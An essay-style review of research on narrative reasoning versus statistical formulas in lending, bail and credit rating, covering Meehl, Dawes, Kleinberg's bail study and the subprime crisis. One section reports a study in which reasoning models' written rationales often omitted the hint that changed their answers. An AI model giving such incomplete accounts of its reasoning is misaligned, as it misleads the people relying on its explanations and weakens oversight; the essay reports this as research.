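Cooper resembles the loan officer who drove to the bakery. A calculation prompted Cooper's inquiry, so models and narratives can be used together. But his case doesn't show that narratives lead to good decisions. Another manager could have trusted an equally plausible executive at a company with a real problem. He could have told the interviewer the same story up to the second irregularity, but he would have been right to sell.

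### What the evidence supports

Cooper was one of 52 experienced fund managers whom Tuckett interviewed in 2007 and 2011. In 45 percent of the 165 accounts of buying a security from the 2007 interviews, managers cited their own exceptional ability or effort in spotting something attractive. Around nine in ten managers gave reasons for excitement about an investment, and about as many raised a doubt in order to answer it. The interviews show what sort of problem fund managers face. As Johnson and colleagues accept, they are weaker evidence of how the managers decided, because people asked to explain a decision are likely to tell a story.

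In one experiment, people predicted the share prices of fictitious companies. In standard financial theory, a price already reflects any public news, so news should not change the forecast. Over two weeks, participants expected prices to rise 4.3 percent without news, rise 10.1 percent after good news and fall 5.9 percent after bad news. Over a year, they expected a rise of 16.1 percent after good news. Participants seem to have sorted companies into good and bad ones and expected the good ones to keep doing well.

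Another experiment tested whether people average over possible futures. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the central bank will raise interest rates, which would bring a share to $80, and a 25 percent chance that it won't, which would leave the share at $100. Weighting each price by its probability gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = $85. Someone who treats the likelier story as certain will say $80, even if the other story implies a price of $140. Participants treated the likelier story as certain, which Johnson and colleagues call digitization. Their forecasts changed substantially when the experiment varied the effect of the likelier policy, but not when it varied the effect of the less likely one.

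These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reason by probabilities. But they support the theory by finding errors characteristic of narrative reasoning, so there is much stronger evidence that people use narratives than that narratives serve them well. Johnson and colleagues reply that behaviour can be mistaken in a laboratory task with a known right answer and still be sensible in a world without one. This is possible, but it makes the benefit hard to test in the situations where they claim it.

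### One story or several

In *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility*, Breithaupt, Hicks and colleagues (2023) argue that people keep several possibilities open throughout a decision, which lets them adapt. They deny that people reduce an unclear situation to one story, or that doing so would help them.

Johnson and colleagues answer that people can consider several futures, but only one at a time, and then provisionally adopt one rather than weighing them all together. In one study, when two stories implied different outcomes, participants still based their forecasts on the more likely story but were less confident in those forecasts. Such doubt could lead someone to hedge. People also take unlikely stories into account when these involve danger or immoral behaviour.

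This brings the two sides fairly close, but the remaining difference matters in lending. If an officer has 100 applicants like the baker and thinks each has a 75 percent chance of repaying, the most likely story about each is that the applicant repays. An officer who treats every one of those stories as true will expect no defaults, when she should expect about 25.

The psychologist Nick Chater objects more radically that people construct narratives afterwards to justify what they have done. Johnson and colleagues accept that this happens, but point out that changing one part of a story in an experiment changes what people then decide, and that expecting to have to justify a choice can affect the choice. The trial experiment also counts against at least the strongest form of Chater's objection.

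### The cost of detail

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, although it can never make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this conjunction effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. In one version, 85 percent of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

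The same temptation arises with the baker's loan. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the café doubles its bread order. If it does, her cash flow has a 90 percent chance of recovering, and if it doesn't, a 40 percent chance. The chance that the café doubles its order and her cash flow recovers is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. The chance that her cash flow recovers, with or without the larger order, is 27 percent plus 0.7 × 0.4, or 55 percent. The version with the café is about half as probable, but a loan committee may well find it more convincing because it includes an explanation of how the recovery would happen.

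Long causal chains have a similar problem. Tuckett and Nikolic break Cooper's reasoning into five causal claims, all of which had to be true for his conclusion to follow. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would have been 59 percent.

The rule that adding detail cannot make a story more likely holds even if probabilities do not exist under radical uncertainty, because every future in which the café doubles its order and the bakery recovers is also a future in which the bakery recovers. Johnson and colleagues themselves hold that people can judge one thing likelier than another without assigning probabilities to either. A better defence of detail is that it gives an officer something to check. She can ring the café about its order, while a bare prediction of recovery gives her nobody to ring, but this justifies the detail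 only if somebody makes the call.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, attacked the habit more broadly in *The Black Swan* (2007). He used the term "narrative fallacy" for people's inability to look at a series of facts without weaving an explanation into them, which makes the world seem more predictable than it is. Some of the theory's own evidence supports him. Participants expected a better trend after a price rise than after a fall, even when experimenters told them the change was random. When they had no explanation for a change, they treated rises more like meaningful signals and falls more like noise, which could help inflate a bubble.

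### Stories that everyone shares

Bhidé feared that a few mistaken lending models could mislead a whole market, and a popular story can do the same. Nyman, Kapadia and Tuckett, whose work Johnson and colleagues summarise, used software to count words expressing excitement and anxiety in Bank of England commentary, brokers' reports and Reuters news. Before the 2008 crisis, writers increasingly wrote about the same topics, with a lot of excitement and little anxiety. A separate analysis of news about Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, found that enthusiasm grew from 2005 to mid-2007 and stopped tracking house prices.

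Nyman and colleagues suggest that such convergence might have served as a warning. Warnings are easier to find after a crash, and there have been too few crashes to show how often the same pattern turns out to be harmless. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that stories will protect people from errors that models spread.

It also threatens the theory's claim that good stories survive. Johnson and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that none of their critics had. A story may spread because it is catchy or signals loyalty to a group, whether or not it helps anyone decide well. They offer no guarantee that useful stories survive and leave the question to future research. In a housing boom, selection may even favour bad stories for a while, since the people who believe that house prices always rise are the ones getting rich.

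### When a number prompts a story

Giving people numbers can prompt storytelling rather than displace it. About half of US employers consider applicants' credit histories, and *The art of deciding with data* (Kiviat, 2019) draws on interviews with 57 hiring professionals about how they get from a credit report to a decision. The reports gave them figures without context, so they imagined what sort of life had led to the debts and judged the person who had lived it.

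A missed payment might follow an operation or a holiday, and a credit report doesn't show which. The loan officer had the same problem with the baker's accounts, but she asked about it and checked the answer with the city. An employer who only imagines an answer is using narrative reasoning without the inquiry that made it valuable in the bakery case. Kiviat (2017) complains in her own summary, *An inside view of credit checks in hiring*, that these readings are subjective and lack an empirical basis. She adds that some employers run the checks partly to show regulators and investors that they have been careful, which fits Porter's account of why officials adopt numbers. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Employers Use Credit Reports in Hiring Decisions*, a policy brief on the study, argues that applicants "should not have to meet vague moral criteria to get jobs", and that employers should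 at least use only the parts of a report known to identify problem employees.

It is less clear how much these stories affect who gets hired. Chicago Booth describes research by Will Dobbie and colleagues in which credit reports had no measurable effect on hiring, since employers also use many other kinds of information. An average effect near zero could mean that the stories rarely matter, or that they help some applicants and harm others.

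### When the model writes the story

A points formula gives a score without a story, and the employers in Kiviat's study supplied the story themselves. A language model can supply one too. Given the baker's file, it can recommend refusal and add three fluent paragraphs about falling income that barely covers debt payments. The loan officer then has a causal account without having asked anyone a question.

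Such an account may not describe what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Newer models have replaced both, and a planted hint is an artificial test, but the results show that a model can produce a coherent rationale that omits the decisive factor, which in lending might be the applicant's postcode.

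Readers may take the length of an explanation as a sign of its quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. The participants were answering quiz-style questions, and length might have less influence on an experienced loan officer reading a memo about a bakery.

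Human rationales can also leave out the real reason, and Chater would say they usually do. But a story in a loan file used to be some evidence that an officer had investigated, because it was hard to write about details such as roadworks without first learning of them. A model can write a plausible memo from the form alone. However, a bank can test a model's rationale by running the same file again with only the postcode changed and checking whether the recommendation changes. It can't test an officer's rationale this way, because the officer will remember the file.

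## The view that formulas should usually replace judgement

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have tested whether a person who looks closely at a case decides it better than a formula would. In most of their comparisons the person did no better, although the writers who defend judgement and narrative mostly assume otherwise.

### People against formulas

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the comparison between formulas and judgement famous with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He was interested in how people turn the facts of a case into a forecast once they have collected them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish a clinical method, in which a person reaches a conclusion by thinking the facts over, perhaps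 with colleagues, from a mechanical method, which uses an equation or some other fixed procedure. The facts can include an interviewer's ratings as well as test results, so the mechanical method still allows someone to gather information in person.

Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with human judgement in predicting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. Most of the human forecasters were clinical psychologists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

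*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled research on human health and behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that it covered 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, and excluded subjects such as horse races and the weather. Formulas did better in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. Some of the formulas' largest leads were in forecasting college grades, job turnover and suicide attempts, and in diagnosing throat infections. Grove and colleagues found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average.

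Both sides can cite the 65 draws, in which the formula and the clinician were about equally accurate. The formula is still quicker and cheaper, and it treats two people with the same answers alike. But people who prefer a human decision lose no accuracy by insisting on one in those cases. Most of the studies concerned patients, so they are only indirect evidence about lending.

### The cost of inconsistency

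Formulas win largely because they weigh the evidence the same way every time. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give each score, and used those weights in a formula to diagnose new patients. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, so Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians departed at random from their own policies. They also cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which consistency accounted for much of the formulas' advantage.

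Surprisingly little inconsistency can make a person's forecasts less accurate than a bad formula's. Suppose that two unrelated facts, debt cover and repayment record, help to predict how well a small firm will do. Both are scaled so that an average firm scores 0 and the variance, a measure of spread, is 1. Debt cover matters twice as much, so the best forecast is 2 × cover + record, which has a variance of 2² + 1² = 5. Luck adds 15, so the total variance in firms' results is 20.

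Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between forecasts and results, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect forecasts. Three forecasters would do as follows:

- The best formula has a correlation of √(5/20) = 0.50. Luck prevents anything better from these two facts.
- A loan officer uses exactly the right weights, but her mood and the file she read before add a random amount, also with a variance of 5. Her correlation is 5/√(10 × 20) = 0.35.
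- A crude formula wrongly gives both facts equal weight. Its correlation is 3/√(2 × 20) = 0.47.

The officer understands lending better than whoever wrote the crude formula, but her judgements are still less accurate than the formula's. She would be more accurate only if the random part of her judgements varied less than a third as much as the consistent part.

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree, whether they come from one person on different days or from several people looking at the same case. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

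Noise adds to error in the same way as bias, a consistent lean in one direction, because the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. If an officer's estimates of default risk are 3 percentage points too low on average and typically vary by 8 points around that average, her average squared error is 3² + 8² = 73. A formula that is always 5 points too low has an average squared error of 25. But it makes the same error about every borrower, which is what Bhidé fears.

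### Formulas with rough weights

The crude formula in the example is a simple case of what the psychologist Robyn Dawes called an improper linear model. A proper model uses the weights that best fit the outcomes of past cases, while an improper one uses weights set in some other way, such as by counting every fact equally. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that even improper models beat people.

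One of Dawes's examples came from his own department at the University of Oregon. Professors rated 111 graduate students some years after admission, and Dawes tried to predict those ratings from test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors'. A proper model's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 when tested on students not used to set its weights, and weighting the three measures equally gave 0.48.

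This comparison is weaker than it looks. Because the committee had changed its rating scale, Dawes could use only 23 students to calculate how well its ratings correlated with later results. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to above 0.5. He also had results only for admitted students, who would all have had fairly good ratings, and this narrow range makes any rating look less predictive than it is.

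The wider pattern is more convincing. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had compared methods across five studies, including the Oregon one and Goldberg's. They also tried random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. The table gives the correlations between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
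|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Random weights did about as well as weights copied from the judges, so the judges' expertise probably contributed nothing to the copied formulas' success beyond showing whether each fact should count for or against a person. Formulas that use the same facts tend to rank people similarly even when their weights differ. Best-fitting weights are also unreliable when data are scarce. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 past cases for every fact in the formula, so a bank with 100 old loans and ten facts about each borrower may do better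 to weight the facts equally.

Dawes also discusses a study in which Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone would have classified 80 percent correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. Dawes chose that ratio after the results were known, so it might do less well on other firms. The officers also could not ask a firm why its ratios looked as they did.

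Dawes thought experts were good at finding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. For him, the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that used the doctors' recorded observations did.

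In the earlier bank example, suppose the officer's visit reveals a third fact that matters as much as debt cover and that the crude formula lacks. Despite the noise in her judgements, her correlation rises to 0.54, higher than either formula's. But if she records the fact and someone adds it to the crude formula with equal weight, the formula reaches 0.65. The visit is well worth making, but the bank would still do better to use the formula to combine what she learns with the other facts.

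This works for something the bank can rate for every applicant, such as quality of management, but not for rare events like roadworks.

Some of the resistance Dawes met had little to do with accuracy. One dean dismissed a formula with a correlation of 0.4, compared with the committee's 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16 percent of the variation is better than explaining 4 percent, and that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest. He overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. He thought the university could learn more from grades earned over three and a half years than from half an hour of talk. He may have been right, but she also lost the chance to speak for herself.

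### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he broke his leg this morning. The formula has no input for broken legs, but anyone sensible would now predict that he will stay at home.

Meehl expected people to claim broken-leg exceptions far too often. A fracture is easy to verify, and everyone knows it disrupts most people's evening plans in much the same way, so nobody needs a psychological theory to predict its effect. Clinicians who set a formula aside seldom have a reason this good. They may be relying on an interpretation of the patient's personality that a colleague would dispute.

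A clue can also be real but too weak to justify an exception to the formula. A 90 percent chance that the man goes means odds of 9 to 1. To make staying at home the better prediction, a new fact would have to be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A broken leg easily meets this condition. But suppose he only mentioned that he was tired, and that people who stay at home say this three times as often as people who go. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so there is still a 75 percent chance that he goes, and predicting that he will stay at home because he is tired makes the forecast worse.

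People may also remember exceptions too well. Dawes points out that a vivid story about someone the formula got wrong often impresses people more than statistics from many cases. He adds that exceptions harm other people. A university that admits a student with a low score because of a special talent must turn away another with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

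The baker's roadworks are fairly close to a broken leg, since the city has the dates and her takings recovered when the street reopened. Her hope that the café will double its order is more like tiredness. An officer who can overrule the score because of the roadworks can usually overrule it because of the hope too, so a bank has to consider how often officers will do each. Researchers can also check Meehl's expectation against actual decisions, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed a way to do so.

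### When intuition deserves trust

If people combine evidence so badly, it is hard to explain how anyone becomes an expert. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options. They spent several years examining their differences and found that they agreed on most points.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable clues to what will happen. It also requires the opportunity to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

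Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. Stock-picking fails the first condition, because share prices already reflect public information.

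Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and so helped to spread the disease and make his predictions come true.

People's confidence in their judgement is a poor guide to their skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each one. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted.

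A loan officer's position is unpromising by these standards. Most borrowers repay whatever she thinks of them, a default may take years to arrive, and she never learns what became of the people she refused. Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms should replace human judgement in approving personal loans, and that doing so has made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper where it has happened. They give no figures, and the baker wants a business loan, for which a visit may reveal more. Even so, an officer who feels sure about a bakery within two minutes of walking in has probably not had the kind of training that would justify her confidence.

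Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to have the clearest advantage in two settings. One is where clues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently. The other is where outcomes are highly predictable and people fail only when their attention lapses, as with automatic trains at airports. If nobody can find any regularity, there is nothing to base a formula on, so their argument gives no reason to prefer one under radical uncertainty.

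### Bail decisions in New York

Many of the older studies used small samples and simple formulas, and some of the people making the judgements were students. Bail decisions allow a much larger test, with court judges and real consequences. Soon after an arrest, an American judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law requires the judge to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

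Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model, which combined many small decision trees, on information judges could see in the file, such as the current charge and the criminal record. They left out race, and tested the model on defendants it had not been trained on. The model predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, because that was the only risk state law told judges to consider. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so "crime" in their headline results refers to missed court dates.

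Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released then missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if the city had released people in order of predicted risk, it could have had 24.7 percent fewer missed appearances while jailing the same number of people, or jailed 41.8 percent fewer people with no more missed appearances. They also found that a suitable ranking could reduce racial disparities in jail at the same time.

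These estimates are seriously limited because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 people have identical files. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those, or 20 percent, miss court. The judge may have jailed the other 40 because of something she noticed in the courtroom, and 40 percent of them might have missed court. A study that assumed the same 20 percent rate for them would then expect 8 missed appearances from releasing them, when there would have been 16. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that the same problem hampers attempts to measure whether bail algorithms discriminate. Banks similarly don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid their loans.

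Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. The most lenient judges release many people, and the records of how those people behaved can be used to work out which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0 percent of defendants and reduced missed appearances by 18.7 percent. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3 percent in order of predicted risk. This calculation is the most persuasive part of the study because it never requires guessing what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

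The larger estimates do require such guesses, since re-ranking everyone means releasing some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. They report broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see. But the gains come from a simulation, and Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such a model to advise judges, who might not follow it.

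They also repeated Goldberg's exercise by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing people in the order this model gave worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. So whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on average. This counts against the idea that seeing someone in person supplies valuable soft information. It is less relevant to the baker's loan officer, who not only saw the baker but also checked her explanation with the city.

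Other risk scores have a weaker record. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The article favours a method similar to Dawes's, which selects a few variables and rounds their weights. A bank or court that uses a formula still has to check that its own formula works.

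### What the contests fix in advance

Critics can accept nearly all of these results and still object to how the studies compare formulas with people. Researchers pick an outcome they can measure, such as a grade or a missed court date. They decide which facts the formula will use, and test it on cases much like those it came from. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their model on a later period than the one they trained it on, but both periods fell within six years in one city. Critics question whether a bank, for example, is pursuing the right outcome, whether it has the relevant facts, and whether next year will resemble last year.

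Kahneman and Klein concede much of this, agreeing that building an algorithm requires confidence in the list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. A comparison between algorithms and people that meets these requirements shows which performs better when they hold, but not how often they hold in a bank or a welfare office.

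Dawes had heard earlier versions of the objection, such as the claim that better judges or more important outcomes would give different results. He called this arguing from a vacuum, because the objectors had not produced an example in 25 years. His answer works well against anyone who claims that better judges exist. It also partly answers the objection about missing facts, since Meehl's clinicians had more information than the formulas and New York's judges could see the defendants, yet the extra information did not help either group beat the formulas. But the clinicians and judges did not necessarily go looking for further facts. To test what the critics value most, a comparison would have to let the loan officer make her visit.

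Defenders can reply to objections about the choice of outcome that a formula forces people to state what they want. In 1974 the Denver police proposed a new bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued over particular bullets until two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separately asked policymakers which effects mattered, such as stopping an attacker and sparing bystanders, and ballistics experts how each bullet rated on those effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. According to Dawes, they found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city adopted it.

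That was a good way to settle a dispute about aims, but it worked because people could name their aims before looking at the options. Moser and colleagues agree with Dewey that people often discover what they care about while examining a case. Someone who holds this view will not think that every decision can be split up like this.

Defenders of formulas say least about what to do when the world changes. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgement and to watch for relevant changes in the environment. People would then have to notice, for example, that the offices near the bakery have emptied, and a contest between people and formulas in a stable setting doesn't test how well they do this.

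## Whether models stopped lenders and rating agencies from looking before 2008

In the ten years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders made more and more subprime loans, meaning home loans to people with a poor credit record or some other sign of high risk. They sold many of these loans to financial firms, which pooled them and sold investors a share of the repayments, a process called securitisation. Rating agencies judged most of the resulting securities to be sound. Borrowers then defaulted in far greater numbers than the standard models predicted, and many of the people who had relied on models to follow the mortgage market turned out to be badly wrong.

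Critics such as Bhidé think models contributed to this by replacing people who would have looked at the borrowers. The lenders who made the loans and the rating agencies that vouched for those loans were best placed to look.

### Why lenders stopped asking

A loan officer who interviews an applicant may learn that he expects to lose his job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders gave up gathering such soft information as they sold more of their loans. An investor cannot check what an officer noticed, so the price he pays for a loan depends only on facts he can verify. For a subprime mortgage, these included the borrower's FICO score, which summarises past repayment, and the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the house's value.

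Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same ratio, and ten of them will default, at a cost of $50,000 each. Interviews cost $200 per applicant and would catch eight of the ten. A lender that keeps its loans spends $20,000 on interviews and avoids $400,000 of losses. A lender that sells every loan avoids no losses, because investors bear them and pay the same whether or not anyone interviewed the borrower. A lender that has to keep a random 5 percent of its loans avoids $20,000 of losses on average, so it breaks even on the interviews. A lender that keeps less than that loses money by interviewing, and it also gives up the profit from selling the eight loans it turns down.

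Rajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which lenders stop gathering soft information if they sell enough of their loans. This happens even though investors know that nobody has screened the borrowers and pay less for the loans. The proof doesn't require a statistical default model, which weakens the case for blaming models. But Rajan and colleagues add that investors won't trade a complicated security easily until there is a standard method of valuing it. Models may therefore have helped to create the market that made interviews unprofitable.

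### Interest rates and defaults

Rajan and colleagues tested the theory on records of subprime loans that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and then sold. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent.

A loan officer who acts on what she learns about borrowers will often charge different rates to two people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Those two numbers explained only about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost 50 percent by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 7 percent a year for scores from 500 to 599, where an interview has most to add, and by about 2.5 percent a year for higher scores. If lenders had simply taken on riskier borrowers because money was cheap, rates should have become more varied.

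Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan, and whether the borrower had fully documented income and assets. They then compared its predictions for later loans with the share that defaulted within two years. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6 percent. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and from 2003 also for those with limited documentation. Soft information should matter most for these groups. The average score in the sample rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so borrowers looked safer by this measure.

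Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, can't account for the errors on loans issued up to 2004, because the national house-price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. For loans issued in 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model using all the earlier years. They then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

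| Defaults the model missed, per 100 loans | Loans issued in 2005 | Loans issued in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model fitted to all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| The same, with later house prices added | 4.9 | 6.1 |

After this allowance for house prices, 59 percent of the error remained for the 2005 loans and 40 percent for the 2006 loans. Some of this remainder may also be due to house prices, because the model was fitted to years in which prices mostly rose and so had little basis for estimating the effect of a fall. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi and Willen, 2011) found that, with the data available before the crisis, a model that followed individual loans would have predicted a smaller rise in foreclosures than one that followed each owner's time in the home.

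### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues describe the model's failure as an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Statistical relationships in past data partly reflect how people behaved under the incentives of the time, so they can stop holding when incentives change and people behave differently.

In the example above, a lender that interviews everyone makes 92 loans, of which two go bad, a default rate of about 2 percent. If it stops interviewing, it makes 100 loans and ten go bad. The default rate for the same score has risen to 10 percent, even though the applicants are no different.

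These results are evidence that a bank's default statistics partly reflect the work of its loan officers, as Hayek's argument about local knowledge suggested they might. A longer run of data could therefore have made the forecasts worse, by adding more loans from the years when officers still asked questions. As a check, Rajan and colleagues tested a model on loans issued with few documents in 1999 and 2000, when lenders still sold a much smaller share of their subprime loans, and its average error was close to zero.

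These figures come from a draft dated January 2009. In the published article, *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) put more emphasis on whether lenders reported a fact to investors. They find that, over time, lenders set interest rates based only on reported facts and ignored other information relevant to credit risk. An unreported fact need not be soft. If a lender had documents showing that a borrower owed money elsewhere, investors could have asked for another column in the spreadsheet. A column would have been much less useful for recording a loan officer's doubts about whether the borrower would keep his job.

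Rajan and colleagues did not observe any interviews. They used what the recorded facts could and could not explain to infer that lenders stopped gathering soft information, and their records don't show how much each lender sold. Lending was also changing in other ways. In *Liar's Loan?*, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014) studied loans from a major national mortgage bank and found that brokers tended to bring in worse loans and that borrowers falsified their information when lenders asked for few documents. A false income is an error in the hard information, although an officer who asked for a payslip might have caught it.

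### How Moody's rated the loans

Investors who never saw the borrowers relied on rating agencies. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report from the official US investigation, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

A mortgage security usually comes in slices called tranches. If a pool of loans is worth $100 million and the top tranche has first claim on $80 million, that tranche loses nothing until the pool has lost $20 million. A rating agency therefore had to estimate how much a pool might lose and how large a cushion the top tranche needed to get AAA, the highest rating.

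Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, in *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, reconstruct how Moody's rated securities backed by loans, using testimony and internal documents that investigators collected after the crisis. An analyst received a spreadsheet describing the loans, ran it through a model and discussed the deal with the issuer. The analyst then took a recommendation to a committee of colleagues, who voted on the rating, so the model informed a decision that people made.

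One of these models, M3, came into use in 2003 and drew on records of more than 500,000 large mortgages to borrowers with good credit. A later version for subprime loans, which Moody's began marketing in 2006, used data on about 2 million such loans but kept M3's simulation of the economy. The simulation generated 1,250 possible futures for factors such as unemployment, inflation and house prices, and Moody's could calculate how each loan would perform in every one.

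House prices then fell by about 38 percent nationally. The simulation had given very little weight to a fall that large. Earlier records showed falls in individual states but not in the country as a whole, and Moody's did not believe there was a national housing bubble. Jay Siegel of Moody's told investigators that the actual fall was "more stressful than the statistics call for". Each of the 1,250 simulated futures also began from the latest economic data and built every quarter on the one before, so simulations run during the boom all started from boom conditions.

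Omidvar and colleagues use the term "dynamic inertia" for the way Moody's kept changing its models without adapting to the market. One of the four mechanisms they identify is "simulation of the unknown future", in which running many scenarios gave staff confidence that they understood what might happen. Another is "bounded retheorization", which means making small changes to an old theory when the situation calls for a new one. Moody's responded to the growth of subprime lending mostly by adjusting its M3 model, and its chief credit officer later testified that past success may have led managers to "merely fine-tune the existing system".

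"Sedimentation of assumptions" means continuing to trust a model's inputs after the conditions they describe have changed. Lenders were asking for fewer documents, and some borrowers had learned to raise their FICO scores, but Moody's kept treating the spreadsheets as accurate. One employee recalled that before 2007 staff did not think they needed the results of checks on the loan files. Mondaq's *Is mortgage underwriting to blame for subprime losses?* reports that a firm called Clayton was doing such checks, and reviewed 911,039 loans for its clients between 2006 and mid-2007.

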